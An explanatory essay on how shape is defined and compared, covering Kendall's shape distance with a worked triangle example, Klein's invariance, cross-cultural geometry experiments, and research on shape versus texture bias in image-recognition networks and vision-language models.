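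The statistician David Kendall defined an object's shape as the geometrical information that remains once we remove its location, scale and rotation. A triangle in the plane has six coordinates, two for each corner. Describing its location takes two numbers, its size one and its rotation one, which leaves two for its shape. If we number the corners, the angles at the first two describe the shape, provided we also record whether the numbers run clockwise or anticlockwise. Kendall used this idea to test whether ancient standing stones lie in straight lines more often than chance would allow. Three stones nearly in a line form a very flat triangle, and he found no more of these than chance would produce.

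### Each set of changes has its own geometry

Kendall's definition is one case of an older, more general idea. In 1872 the German mathematician Felix Klein proposed that a geometry is the study of what a chosen set of transformations leaves unchanged. The set must be a group, which means that it includes the transformation that does nothing, that every transformation in it can be undone by another in the set, and that doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single transformation in the set.

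These conditions make "same shape" a strict relation. If A has the same shape as B, and B has the same shape as C, then A has the same shape as C. Resemblance doesn't always carry over in this way, since, as Otsuka points out, a person may resemble both a grandfather and a grandmother who don't resemble each other.

Whether two figures have the same shape depends on which changes we allow:

| Allowed changes | Letter F and its mirror image | Small F and large F | Square and longer rectangle | Straight wire and the same wire bent into a U |
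| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slide, turn | different | different | different | different |
| Slide, turn, flip | same | different | different | different |
| Slide, turn, resize (Kendall) | different | same | different | different |
| All of these, plus stretching in one direction | same | same | same | different |
| Any bending or stretching without tearing or joining | same | same | same | same |

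*Visual foundations of Euclidean geometry* (Izard, Pica and Spelke, 2022) also mentions projective geometry, in which all the shadows one object casts under different lamps count as the same form, however much they differ in size and outline.

Klein's scheme does not single out one row of the table as correct. Someone sorting gloves into pairs has to distinguish mirror images, but someone counting gloves does not. The invariance account can therefore be used to decide whether a figure belongs to a concept only after someone has chosen which changes to allow.

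### Comparing three triangles

Kendall's definition also leads to a calculation. Here are three triangles with numbered corners:

| Corner | Triangle A | Triangle B | Triangle C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (20, 2) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (6, 0) | (20, 17) | (6, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (11, 2) | (3, 3) |

We compare the triangles as they stand by squaring the distances between matching corners, adding the squares and taking the square root. By this measure, C is much closer to A than B is. A and C share two corners and their third corners are 3 apart, so the result for them is 3, while the result for A and B is 31.8.

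The first step in comparing their shapes is to remove location by subtracting the average of each triangle's corners. The average is (2, 1) for A and (17, 7) for B, which gives:

A: (−2, −1), (4, −1), (−2, 2)
B: (3, −5), (3, 10), (−6, −5)

Next we remove size. A triangle's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates after centring, which is √30 ≈ 5.48 for A and √204 ≈ 14.28 for B. Dividing by these gives two triangles of size 1:

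A: (−0.37, −0.18), (0.73, −0.18), (−0.37, 0.37)
B: (0.21, −0.35), (0.21, 0.70), (−0.42, −0.35)

The last step is to turn B until it fits A as closely as possible. Write (x, y) for a corner of A and (u, v) for the matching corner of B, and add up over the three corners:

P = Σ (xu + yv) ≈ 0.038
Q = Σ (xv − yu) ≈ 0.997

The best turn is clockwise through the angle whose tangent is Q/P, about 88 degrees. It takes B's corners to (−0.34, −0.22), (0.71, −0.18) and (−0.37, 0.41), which are very close to A's. The distance that remains is

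d = √(2 − 2√(P² + Q²)) ≈ 0.07

This distance is 0 for identical shapes and can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. The same steps for C, and for A's mirror image with its corners numbered in the same order, give:

| Compared with A | Distance before alignment | Distance after alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 31.8 | 0.07 |
| C | 3 | 0.40 |
| Mirror image of A | 12 | 0.75, or 0 if flips are allowed |

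B is like a variant, since it looks far from A until we line the two up, and C is like a lookalike. But although A and B are both right-angled, A's shorter sides are in the ratio 2 to 1 and B's are in the ratio 5 to 3, so they are different shapes under Kendall's definition. So are almost any two triangles that people draw by hand.

We could call two shapes the same if the remaining distance is below 0.1. A and B would then count as the same, but sameness would again become a matter of resemblance, because a chain of triangles, each within 0.1 of the next, can lead from A to C. In practice, then, people who compare shapes use invariance to decide which differences to ignore completely and similarity to deal with the rest.

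### Which changes people ignore

Psychologists have tested which differences people notice in figures, including people who have never studied geometry. For *Core Knowledge of geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2006), Pierre Pica visited Mundurukú villages in the Brazilian Amazon, where most participants had little or no schooling and no rulers or maps. Each participant saw slides with six pictures, five of which shared a geometric property that the sixth lacked, and pointed to the "weird" or "ugly" one. On one slide, five pictures were trapezoids and the sixth was another four-sided figure. The pictures varied in size and orientation so that these differences would not reveal the answer.

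The Mundurukú chose the intended picture 66.8% of the time, when guessing would give 16.6%, and were above chance on all but 6 of the 45 slides. Mundurukú children did as well as the adults. American children performed at the same level and found the same slides hard, while American adults did better.

Dehaene and colleagues gave two responses to the possible objection that participants just picked the picture that looked least like the others. They argued that judgements of visual similarity reflect deep features of the mind, and they added a second test. Participants saw a simple map of three containers with a star on one of them, then turned round and searched the real containers for a hidden object. They looked in the right place first 71% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and it made no difference whether the map was turned relative to the scene. They must have matched the arrangement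 on paper to one about ten times larger on the ground, which is hard to explain by overall visual likeness.

Izard and colleagues later used the odd-one-out task to find out which changes people ignore. They drew L-shaped figures from two lines, the shorter 0.7 times as long as the longer, and turned each figure to a different angle. The odd figure differed from the other five in size by a factor of three, in the angle between its lines by the same factor, or in being their mirror image. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 16.7%:

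| Group | Size | Angle | Mirror image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American, 3–5 years | 56 | 36 | 16 |
| American, 6–8 years | 86 | 82 | 13 |
| American, 9–12 years | 88 | 97 | 15 |
| American adults | 95 | 95 | 43 |
| Mundurukú, 5–15 years | 93 | 90 | 16 |
| Mundurukú adults | 97 | 97 | 12 |

On other trials, the team varied a second property at random across all six figures. Random mirror reversals did not make the figure with the odd size or angle harder to find. For everyone except the youngest children, random variation in angle made the odd size harder to find, and vice versa.

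Most participants therefore treated figures as the same if they could slide, turn and flip one onto the other (the second row of the table of changes). Kendall's definition instead ignores size and counts mirror images as different.

However, the task was to find the most different picture, and on the size trials the only candidate was the figure of a different size. One American adult protested that the figures were "all the same" before settling for that one. Irrelevant angles also distracted older children and adults more than irrelevant sizes did, so they may well have considered angle more important. Participants were also able to see mirror reversal. In other experiments, even infants have told rotated mirror images apart. American adults took about 10 seconds on the mirror-image trials and 4 on the others, and reported mentally rotating the figures.

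People don't always treat a turned figure as the same shape. Many see a square and a diamond as different figures, although turning one by 45 degrees produces the other, and young children are reluctant to call a triangle a triangle unless it is upright. The evidence suggests that people can use several rules for which changes leave a shape the same, and that the task affects which rule they use.

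### Image models on the same slides

Wang and Varma gave the odd-one-out slides to eight image models (*Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, 2025 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society). Three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image. Two were transformers, which cut an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. The other three were vision-language models, which had learned to match pictures with captions.

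The researchers inferred each model's answer from its internal activity instead of asking it a question. They fed each picture into the network and recorded the activity in its last hidden layer as a list of numbers. They then compared each picture's list with the other five and took the picture with the lowest average similarity as the answer. In effect, they applied the similarity account to features that the network had learned for other purposes.

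| Model or group | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Western adults, 18–25 years | 85.1% |
| Mundurukú adults and children | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | 48.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet (convolutional) | 37.8% |
| CLIP with a transformer (vision-language) | 37.8% |
| Western children, 3–6 years | 37.7% |
| CLIP with a convolutional network (vision-language) | 33.3% |
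| ALIGN (vision-language) | 24.4% |
| Guessing | 16.7% |

The figures for Western children and adults come from *Development of Sensitivity to Geometry in Visual Forms* (Izard and Spelke, 2009). Small differences between scores in the table mean little. For example, the study describes 43 items, but every model's score is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests 45 items were scored.

The 43 concepts fall into seven classes. Every group and model did best on Euclidean geometry, such as points in a line. In every class, the transformers did at least as well as the young children but worse than the Mundurukú. No model scored above 33% on symmetrical figures, but that class has only three items, so 33% is one correct answer. The transformers' scores across the seven classes correlated with the children's at 0.93 for ViT and 0.91 for DINOv2.

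Wang and Varma take this to support the view that people could learn geometric concepts "for free" by learning to see, without any inborn knowledge of geometry. The models show that some of these distinctions can emerge from training on ordinary photographs. But a correlation over seven points is weak evidence that the same concepts are hard for models and children for the same reasons, and the best model was still far behind people with no schooling.

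In a follow-up, Wang and Varma (2025), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts in Humans*, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and tested it after each of 90 passes through the training images. They compared its progress with the scores of 400 people aged 6 to 51, who improved with age in all seven classes:

| Class | Items | Mundurukú in 2006 | ResNet-50 during training |
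| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topology, e.g. holes | 4 | did well | improved |
| Euclidean geometry, e.g. points in a line | 8 | did well | improved |
| Geometrical figures, e.g. circles | 9 | did well | improved |
| Metric properties, e.g. equal distances | 7 | found harder | improved |
| Symmetrical figures | 3 | found harder | low, hardly changed |
| Chiral figures, i.e. mirror images | 4 | did poorly on two items | low, hardly changed |
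| Geometrical transformations | 8 | did poorly | low, hardly changed |

The researchers suggest that the last three classes may depend on inborn knowledge or on mathematics lessons. The low score on mirror images has a simpler explanation. As is usual with such networks, the training program flipped each photograph left to right half the time and kept its label, which rewarded the network for treating mirror images as the same. The program also cropped the photographs at random, enlarged the crops and changed their proportions by up to a third, which rewarded the network for ignoring size and moderate stretching. It did not turn the photographs. In Klein's terms, the engineers chose a different set of allowed changes from the one the slides test. This does not explain every result, because the network still improved on metric properties, but a low score on mirror images is weak evidence about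 what a learner could pick up from experience.

In *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models*, Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chatbot that accepts pictures. They showed it redrawn versions of the slides, 20 times each, and showed the same versions to 15 American adults. Gemini scored above chance but did worse on most slides than either the Americans or the Mundurukú.

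The team then redrew four of the items with all six pictures at the same orientation, so that nobody had to turn a figure mentally. People did about equally well on all versions. Gemini did nearly as well as people when every picture was at 90 degrees, worse at other angles, and very badly when each picture had a different orientation. It could apparently detect the relevant property but lost track of it when the figures were turned. An average over all the slides would have hidden this failure of invariance. Kosoy and colleagues note that the odd-one-out task has no strictly correct answer, so the model may sometimes have sorted the pictures by a property the designers did not intend.

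*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) describes a larger test of the same kind, with 100 newly generated slides for each of 37 concepts. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 VL. The study attributes the differences between people and models to the models' trouble processing a picture one step at a time.

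### Shape as a record of what happened

The psychologist Michael Leyton proposed in the 1980s that people see a shape as the result of a process. In his experiments, people who saw a tilted parallelogram tended to think of an upright parallelogram, then a rectangle and then a square, as though undoing a series of changes. Leyton therefore treats the parallelogram as a square that something has pushed out of shape, whereas Klein's approach classes the two figures as the same or different without putting either first.

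Leyton's "process grammar" extends this to curved outlines. It starts from the points where an outline curves most or least sharply, such as the tip of a bump or the bottom of a dent. Each point lies at the end of a local axis of symmetry, and Leyton took the point as a sign that a force had acted along that axis. A bump suggests that something pushed outwards, and a dent that something pushed inwards. The grammar is a short list of rules for how one outline can develop into another. For example, a flattened side can become a dent, and a bump can split in two.

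A croissant and a bitten cookie show a limit of this approach. Their outlines have similar hollows, but people see the croissant as bent and the cookie as missing a piece. In *Visual perception of shape altered by inferred causal history*, Spröte, Schmidt and Fleming (2016) tested whether this impression affects how people see the rest of the object.

In the first experiment, 13 people placed ten dots along the central axis of ten symmetrical shapes, five of which had a bite taken out. For the bitten shapes, they put the dots where the axis of the whole object would have been, sometimes across the empty space of the bite. They had been told to do this whenever a shape seemed to be missing a piece, but six other people did the same without the instruction.

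The second experiment used eleven unfamiliar irregular shapes, each in three versions. One was complete, one had a jagged bite taken out, and one had the same bite with its edges smoothed, so that the hollow looked like a natural part of the object. This time people did not ignore the bites without prompting. Most of the 14 participants asked which axis the experimenters wanted, and the experimenters told them to imagine the unbitten shape if they saw a bite, without saying which shapes had one. For nine of the eleven shapes, the axes they marked on the bitten version were closer to those on the complete version than to those on the smoothed one.

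The third experiment avoided that instruction by asking 12 people to mark the front and back of four new shapes. This table gives the correlations between their answers for each pair of versions, and between the images themselves:

| Versions compared | Where people put front and back | Images, pixel by pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete and bitten | 0.89 | below 0.01 |
| Complete and smoothed | 0.38 | below 0.01 |
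| Bitten and smoothed | 0.39 | 0.93 |

The bitten and smoothed versions looked almost the same, but people treated the bitten one like the complete one. When they had to mark the centre, however, the differences between the pairs were not significant, partly because many people avoided putting a dot in the empty space.

This is good evidence that people can discount a bite when they judge an object's shape, though the experiment was small, with four shapes and 12 people. Each participant also saw all three versions of every shape several times, and may have remembered the complete one. But memory alone would not explain why they used the complete shape to judge the jagged version and not the smoothed one. *The causal future*, a later study of attention, supports the same conclusion. It reports that once people had looked at a bitten shape for long enough, they reacted faster to punctuation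 marks that appeared near its intact part.

The results do not support the origin account as it applied to the raccoon. Spröte and colleagues made the smoothed shapes from the bitten ones, so both had lost the same piece and had nearly the same history. People responded to the history a shape appeared to have, which they inferred from its jagged edge. This apparent history is part of a thing's appearance, so a lookalike with a different actual history can share it.

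Still, the bitten cookie is a problem for the invariance account, because no slide, turn or change of size makes it match a whole cookie. Adding bites to the allowed changes doesn't solve this. Klein's scheme requires every change to be reversible, so we would also have to allow putting pieces back. Removing and adding pieces freely can turn any figure into any other, so all figures would have the same shape. People avoid this result by accepting only some missing pieces as bites, based on what they think probably happened to the object.

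### Does invariance compete with definition?

A single shape can be defined by the properties that stay the same when a figure is moved, turned or resized. Triangle A has a right angle at corner 1 and an angle of about 26.6 degrees at corner 2, and corners 1, 2 and 3 run anticlockwise. Any triangle with these properties can be moved, turned and resized to match A, and no other triangle can. The properties are therefore each necessary and together sufficient, as the definitional account requires.

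Many geometric concepts cover more than one shape, and we can capture some of them by allowing more kinds of change. If we allow stretching, for example, we can turn any triangle into any other, so all triangles fall into one class. We also need stretching to treat a square and a longer rectangle as the same, but the stretch that turns an upright square into a rectangle turns a square standing on its corner into a lozenge, which is not a rectangle. No set of changes to the whole plane groups all rectangles together and excludes every other shape, even though we can easily define them as figures with four straight sides and four right angles.

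That definition does depend on invariance in another way. Right angles survive sliding, turning and resizing, while "five centimetres long" and "pointing upwards" do not. The allowed changes therefore determine which properties a definition of a shape may mention, but not which of them it should require, so invariance helps in forming a definition more than it competes with one.

Otsuka describes a similar idea in machine learning. Psychologists who build similarity models usually start from a list of features, but some machine learning researchers start from the ways a thing can vary and count each independent kind of change as one feature. If hair length in a picture of a face can change without hair colour changing, length and colour are two features, and a good internal representation should represent them separately. This approach could also help the definitional account by suggesting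 which features a definition should use.

This approach helps less with coffee because roasting and brewing can't be undone, so the steps through which coffee remains coffee don't form a group in Klein's sense. Otsuka concedes that even in geometry, the full set of allowed changes is hard to write down except for the most general transformations, such as sliding, turning and resizing. Nobody has written one down for a concept like *face* or *chair*.

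## Shape against texture in image recognition

Young children rely heavily on shape when they learn what to call things, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds a small wooden object shaped like a U and called it a "dax". They asked which other objects were daxes. The children mostly accepted things of the same shape, even if they were much bigger or made of another material, and tended to reject things that matched the dax in everything but shape. The preference for shape was weaker when the experimenters asked about similarity without using a name.

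Researchers disagree about why children attend to shape when they hear a new name. Smith thinks they learn the habit because many early nouns, such as "cup" and "ball", each name things that have similar shapes. In 2002 Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for invented categories based on shape. Over the following weeks, these children learned everyday object names faster than untrained children, though the groups were small.

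Paul Bloom and others think children take a name to stand for a kind of thing, and use shape because it is usually the best visible evidence of kind. If so, children should stop relying on shape when they have better evidence. Deborah Kemler Nelson and colleagues found in 2000 that two-year-olds who could try out a new gadget often extended its name to other objects that did the same thing. But Landau, Smith and Jones had reported in 1998 that young children extended names by shape even after learning what the objects were for, while adults used function. Whether children use function may depend on how easily they can see the connection between an object's structure and its use.

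Other results fit both views. When Jones, Smith and Landau added eyes to their objects, children wanted the texture to match as well as the shape. The children may have concluded that the objects were animals, or just learned that things with eyes and the same name tend to share both shape and texture. Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman got a similar effect by changing only the story, telling three-year-olds either that an object had a loving mother and father or that somebody had made it to do a job. Smith and her colleagues replied that words like "mother" are learned cues too.

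### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs) on pictures whose shape and texture came from different objects. A typical picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

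They made these pictures by style transfer, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels until the image matches two others in different respects. Its contours have to match the cat photograph, and its texture statistics have to match the elephant skin. The program takes both from the activity of an image network. The texture statistics record how strongly each pair of the network's pattern detectors responds together:

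Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the response of detector i at position k in the image. The sum runs over all positions, so shuffling them leaves G unchanged. Texture in this sense is also an invariant, though shuffling is a much more destructive change than sliding or turning. But each detector covers a small neighbourhood, so small shapes can survive as part of the "texture". For bottles, the texture image was a photograph of many bottles side by side.

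The team used 16 everyday categories and made five pictures for every pairing of a shape with a texture, or 1,280 in all. They left out of the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The measure is:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

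Answers that match neither category do not count.

| | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks had correctly classified every original photograph and texture, so they could recognise both in isolation.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed networks' reliance on texture to the training photographs. A network restricted to squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline, had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. If texture is enough to classify the photographs, training on them does little to make a network learn shape. The team then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The restricted network's top-five accuracy was only 10% when it was trained and tested on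 these pictures, while the shape bias of a ResNet-50 trained on them rose to 81%.

### Problems with the measure

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can hide how well a network recognises anything. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at textures. If a network goes from 20% shape answers and 60% texture answers to 15% of each, its shape bias doubles from 25% to 50%, even though it has become worse at both.

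A network's measured shape bias also depends on which answers it may give. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from the full set of labels, on average 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. With a restricted list, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. Based on these averages, the shape bias was 16% with the full set and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and pictures.

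The human score of 95.9% is doubtful too. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the style-transfer pictures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People can't choose a texture they don't recognise, so part of the human score probably reflects textures that were hard to recognise.

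Burgert, Stoll and colleagues at the BIFOLD institute in Berlin add, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. They also argue that the networks had more texture to use because it filled the background as well as the object. The background made a large difference. When Doshi, Konkle and colleagues blanked it out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), networks' shape bias rose about as much as it does after training on repainted photographs.

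Kim and colleagues' replacement test uses separate images for shape and texture, drawn from classes that people recognise easily. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right label first, ½ if second, and so on. This measures sensitivity to each cue much better, but it no longer tests which cue a network follows when the two conflict in a single object.

### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues removed cues instead of opposing them. They took 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and the last version was in greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the pictures. These are the percentages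 of their original accuracy that they kept:

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | No colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP with a transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

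The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and nearly three-quarters when the image pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Better training reduces this reliance considerably, and the vision-language model CLIP came closest to people.

The results don't fully support the second half of that conclusion. A network that can recognise a cat by either its fur or its ears will do well when one of them is missing, but may still rely on the fur when the two conflict. The filter also left much of the texture in place. With nearly the same settings, it preserved about 80% of the shape information and about half of the texture, by the team's own measures. The 3 by 3 test is weak evidence about overall shape, because one piece showing a cat's face is enough to identify the cat, and people kept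 97% of their accuracy with the pieces in the wrong places.

The method does have the advantage that it can be used on satellite images, for which hybrids like the elephant-skinned cat are no use. BIFOLD's *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI "Sees" Images* explains that the project grew out of an attempt to compare models trained on such images with models trained on everyday photographs. When the researchers trained the same type of network on different material, it depended most on shape for everyday photographs, on colour for many kinds of medical image, and on texture for satellite images. This is sensible, since a wheat field, for example, can be almost any shape, and its texture from above is a better sign of what it is.

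### One set of patches, two animals

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that cannot be solved using texture alone. They made pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square patches are arranged to form different objects, such as a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

To make a pair, they used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture that fits a description by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the program computed one correction to make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another to make the second look more like an elephant. It then moved the second correction back to the patches' original positions and combined the two, so each patch gradually came to fit both animals.

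The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both pictures. One that answers "wolf" to both has half its answers right but scores nothing, and random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, and the best came close to human performance:

| Model | Pairs correct |
| --- | --- |
| SigLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 78% |
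| DINOv2 (transformer trained without labels) | 61% |
| ViT (transformer trained on labelled photographs) | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| BagNets (limited to small squares) | 1–6% |

The SigLIP and ViT models in the table have similar ImageNet accuracy, at 75% and 76%, so accuracy does not reveal the difference between them. The BagNets, the kind of restricted network that Geirhos and colleagues used, score low, which counts against the worry that a model could score well by looking at the joins between patches.

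Networks' anagram scores correlate with their shape bias at 0.64, but training on repainted photographs raised shape bias a lot and hardly improved anagram scores. Such training seems to teach a network to ignore texture without teaching it how the parts of an animal fit together. In DINOv2, recognising how the parts fit together depends on information passing between distant patches of the image. Its anagram score dropped sharply when the researchers let each patch in a middle layer receive information only from nearby patches, and barely changed when they blocked the nearby patches instead.

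### Shading on solid objects

Style transfer and flat silhouettes both tend to lose the shading that shows an object is solid. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, kept the shading by starting from 100 3D computer models of objects in ten categories. They rendered each model from 12 directions in each of 100 textures, always on a black background, which gave 120,000 images with shading and 120,000 without.

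They scored five networks by whichever category the network considered most likely. The 125 students had separate blocks of trials in which they had to name the shape or the texture:

| | Shape correct | Texture correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks, no shading | 35% | 27% |
| Networks, with shading | 46% | 19% |
| People, no shading | 87% | 56% |
| People, with shading | 92% | 58% |

The two tasks are different because nobody asked the networks to identify specifically the shape or the texture. But the networks would still have done worse than people did on shape even if all their texture answers had counted as correct shape answers.

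The ordinary ResNet-50 gave more shape answers than texture answers even without shading, with a shape bias of 56%, compared with 22% in the original experiment. The plain background presumably explains much of the difference. Cutler and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs. Its shape bias was only 58%, so the large benefit that Geirhos and colleagues found for repainting may be partly specific to style-transfer pictures.

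People recognised objects seen from a typical angle 95% of the time, with or without shading. For awkward angles, such as an elephant from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. Shading raised the networks' accuracy by 12 percentage points at typical angles and 8 at awkward ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, whereas networks use it as another surface pattern, which helps most with the views most common in their training images.

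Their last experiment complicates this. They retrained only the final layer of a ViT to name shapes, and its accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to 98%. The earlier layers must already have carried most of the necessary information, which the network had not been using. When they retrained every layer using only shaded images of objects from typical angles, the network recognised unshaded objects from unusual angles 97% of the time, better than people. But it had trained on the same 100 objects, so it may have learned those particular objects rather than how solid shapes look from different angles.

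### Whether convolution is to blame

The test results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A standard ResNet-50 behaves roughly like a network that recognises small pieces of a picture, such as a patch of fur or the curve of an ear, and adds up the evidence, largely ignoring where the pieces are. For such a network, elephant skin all over a picture would easily outweigh a cat's outline. Smoothing the fur would hurt accuracy only somewhat, because the ear remains, but cutting up the ear would hurt it a lot. Two animals made of the same patches would be hard to tell apart.

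In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that the cause is convolution itself. The detectors in a convolutional network are small, and the network repeatedly merges neighbouring responses, which discards their exact positions. Kayyam believes only new architectures, not more data, will fix this.

Kayyam trained networks to tell squares from circles in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Every square in the 5,000 training images had stripes and every circle had dots, so either shape or texture was enough to tell them apart. The networks were almost perfect until Kayyam swapped the fillings, when they followed the filling and got the shape wrong. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

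This shows that a network able to use either cue favors texture over shape when both are perfectly reliable. It is weaker evidence that convolution causes the preference. Kayyam also reports an advantage for texture in two comparison models without convolution, a transformer and a plain network in which every pixel connects to every unit of the next layer. If so, convolution can't be the whole explanation. The training also didn't specify whether a striped circle should count as a "square", so calling the network's answer wrong assumes that it was supposed to learn shape.

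Geirhos and colleagues achieved 81% by training with repainted photographs, but Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour without changing its mechanism. The anagram results support this, but they also show that changing the architecture is not enough. ViT scored 24% and SigLIP 78%, although both are transformers of the same size and design, so what they learned from evidently matters a great deal.

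### Shifting the preference with words

Vision-language models can take instructions, so a user can ask for the shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) gave the cat-and-elephant pictures to a range of chatbots that accept images. When asked a neutral question, the chatbots showed a shape bias of 53% to 74%, higher than most older networks but well below humans.

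The researchers then had a language model write instructions and revise them, based on how the answers changed, to push the bias one way or the other. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, instructions that favoured texture lowered the shape bias to 49%, and those that favoured shape raised it to 72%. InternVL-Chat's accuracy, meaning the share of answers that matched either cue, hardly changed. The language model tuned the instructions on the test pictures themselves, so the range might be different for new ones.

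In most of the models tested, asking for texture had more effect than asking for shape, which suggests that the models already used shape by default. People's shape bias is also hard to change through instructions. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to ignore shape and report the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

Gavrikov and colleagues also measured how three of the models distributed confidence across the possible answers. The models assigned nearly all their confidence to one cue and almost none to the other, although their image-processing part had passed on information about both. As with the retrained ViT, the network could use more information than its default answers showed. These chatbots are several generations old, and newer ones may respond to instructions quite differently.

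### Training on an infant's view of the world

A newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs that gained sharpness, contrast and colour as human vision does. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and spread those years over the course of training.

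Blur decreases with simulated age, and colour fades in according to

I(t) = (1 − S(t)) × grey image + S(t) × colour image

where S(t) is sensitivity to colour at age t, from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. For contrast, the program breaks each picture down into waves, from broad ones that carry the main masses of light and dark to narrow ones that carry fine detail. It deletes every wave weaker than a threshold:

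T(t) = P × β × (1 − C(t)) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the strongest wave, C(t) is contrast sensitivity at age t in months, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are fixed settings. As C(t) approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero, which leaves the whole picture intact.

A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and recognised 63% of objects. With the infant sequence, its shape bias rose to 70% and its accuracy to 65%. Other settings gave a shape bias of 83% or 90%, and the 83% result came with a loss of about four points of accuracy. Children aged four to six chose the shape on 88% of these pictures.

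Lu and colleagues found that contrast mattered far more than blur, which earlier researchers had mostly credited. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, blur alone 41%, and the full combination 85%. The same distortions had a weaker effect in a random order. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes a related scheme that trains on videos and adds the smooth continuity of an infant's visual experience.

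The effect also carried over to another test, in which the elements of a natural scene are arranged to form a hidden shape that people find easily. The ordinary ResNet-50 found the shape 9% of the time, one trained on repainted photographs 14%, and the most shape-biased of the infant-trained networks 36%.

Lu and colleagues compare the early appearance of the preference for shape, at about 20 simulated months, with the shape bias of toddlers. The comparison is loose, because Landau's children had to guess what else a new name applied to, whereas the network chose among categories it had been trained on. But the network had no concept of makers, uses or kinds, so a preference for shape as strong as a child's can develop without any belief that shape is a clue to them.

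### Shape is still a surface property

Shape is something an observer can see directly, so a preference for it over texture is a preference for one kind of surface similarity over another. The exemplar formula makes this plain. Let a remembered cat and a remembered elephant differ by 1 in shape and by 1 in texture. The hybrid matches the cat in shape and the elephant in texture, so its distance from the cat is the attention weight on texture, and its distance from the elephant is the weight on shape. The probability of the answer "cat" is then

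P(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (w_shape − w_texture)))

With the sensitivity c set to 10 and weights that add up to 1, a shape weight of 0.66 gives the human figure of 96%, and a shape weight of 0.44 gives ResNet-50's 22%. In this model, a moderate difference in attention accounts for the whole contrast between people and the network.

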